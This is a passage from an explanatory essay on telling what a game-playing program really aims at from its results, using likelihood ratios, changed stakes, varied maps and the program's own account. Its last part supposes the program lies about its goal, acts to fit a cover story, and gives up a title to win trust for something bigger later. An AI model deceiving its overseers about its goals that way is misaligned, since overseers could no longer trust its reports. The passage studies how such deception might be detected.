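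Suppose A's developers built it to collect gold, and capturing a capital yields the gold in its treasury. A then takes B's capital in most games for the gold, and B's defeats are a by-product. If this explanation also gives B a 0.8 chance of losing each game, ten straight losses favour it over equality by the same 110 to 1, but they don't distinguish it from the other explanations.

B could change the stakes to help tell whether A wants to win or only wants gold. The evidence of deliberate losing in sumo and basketball also came from changes in what a result was worth. B could choose a map on which the treasuries are empty and all the gold is in distant mines. If A wants to win, B should still lose about 80 per cent of games. If A wants only gold, it may leave her capital alone, and her chance of losing might fall to 50 per cent. Four losses in ten games would then favour the gold explanation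 over a wish to win by about 37 to 1.

That result wouldn't show that A is weak, because A was busy with the mines. Its earlier victories show that it can capture a capital B is defending, whatever its reason for doing so. If B decides that A has become easy to beat and then plays it for a full treasury, she will probably lose.

An aim other than winning can also exaggerate differences between opponents. Suppose A wants to finish each game as soon as possible. The quickest way may be to capture the capital against a weak player and to resign against a strong one. A would then have a long run of wins against the weaker player and a long run of losses to the stronger one, even if the two were fairly close in strength. If the rules allowed players to call off a game without a result, B could test for this aim by offering to do so when A was about to win. A would refuse if it wanted to win, but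 should accept if it wanted a short game.

Each of these tests works only for an aim that B has thought of. The map with empty treasuries, for example, would not reveal a preference for short games. B can test more broadly by playing on many different maps and looking for what A achieves on all of them. In the original ten games, A may have finished with the capital, the most gold and the most territory every time, so any of the three could have been its aim. B needs maps on which A can't get all three.

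### The opponent's own account

If A can use language, B could ask A what it is trying to do, but even an honest answer may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which people failed to notice their own biases. They conclude that an observer can't simply adopt a person's own assessment of how rational they are. A program's account could also be wrong if one part of the software chooses the moves and another writes the explanation.

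An answer from a system that may be lying is evidence only to the extent that the system would have answered differently if the facts were different. If A would claim to want only victory whatever its real aim was, the claim is not evidence of that aim. If A would make the claim 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent when it was false, the claim favours A wanting only victory by 1.5 to 1. A single defeat gives B slightly stronger evidence against equality, at 1.6 to 1. Asking again would add little, because A would probably repeat itself.

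B can learn more by using A's answer to make a prediction. If A says it wants only gold, it should ignore her capital when the treasury is empty. But if A benefits from being believed, it may leave the capital alone to match its story. B therefore needs a test in which keeping up the story would mean giving up whatever A secretly wants. If she suspects A really wants to win, she could hold the test in the final of a tournament, on a map where A has to choose between the gold and the title. A might still give up the title to support its story if it expected B's trust to help it win something bigger later.
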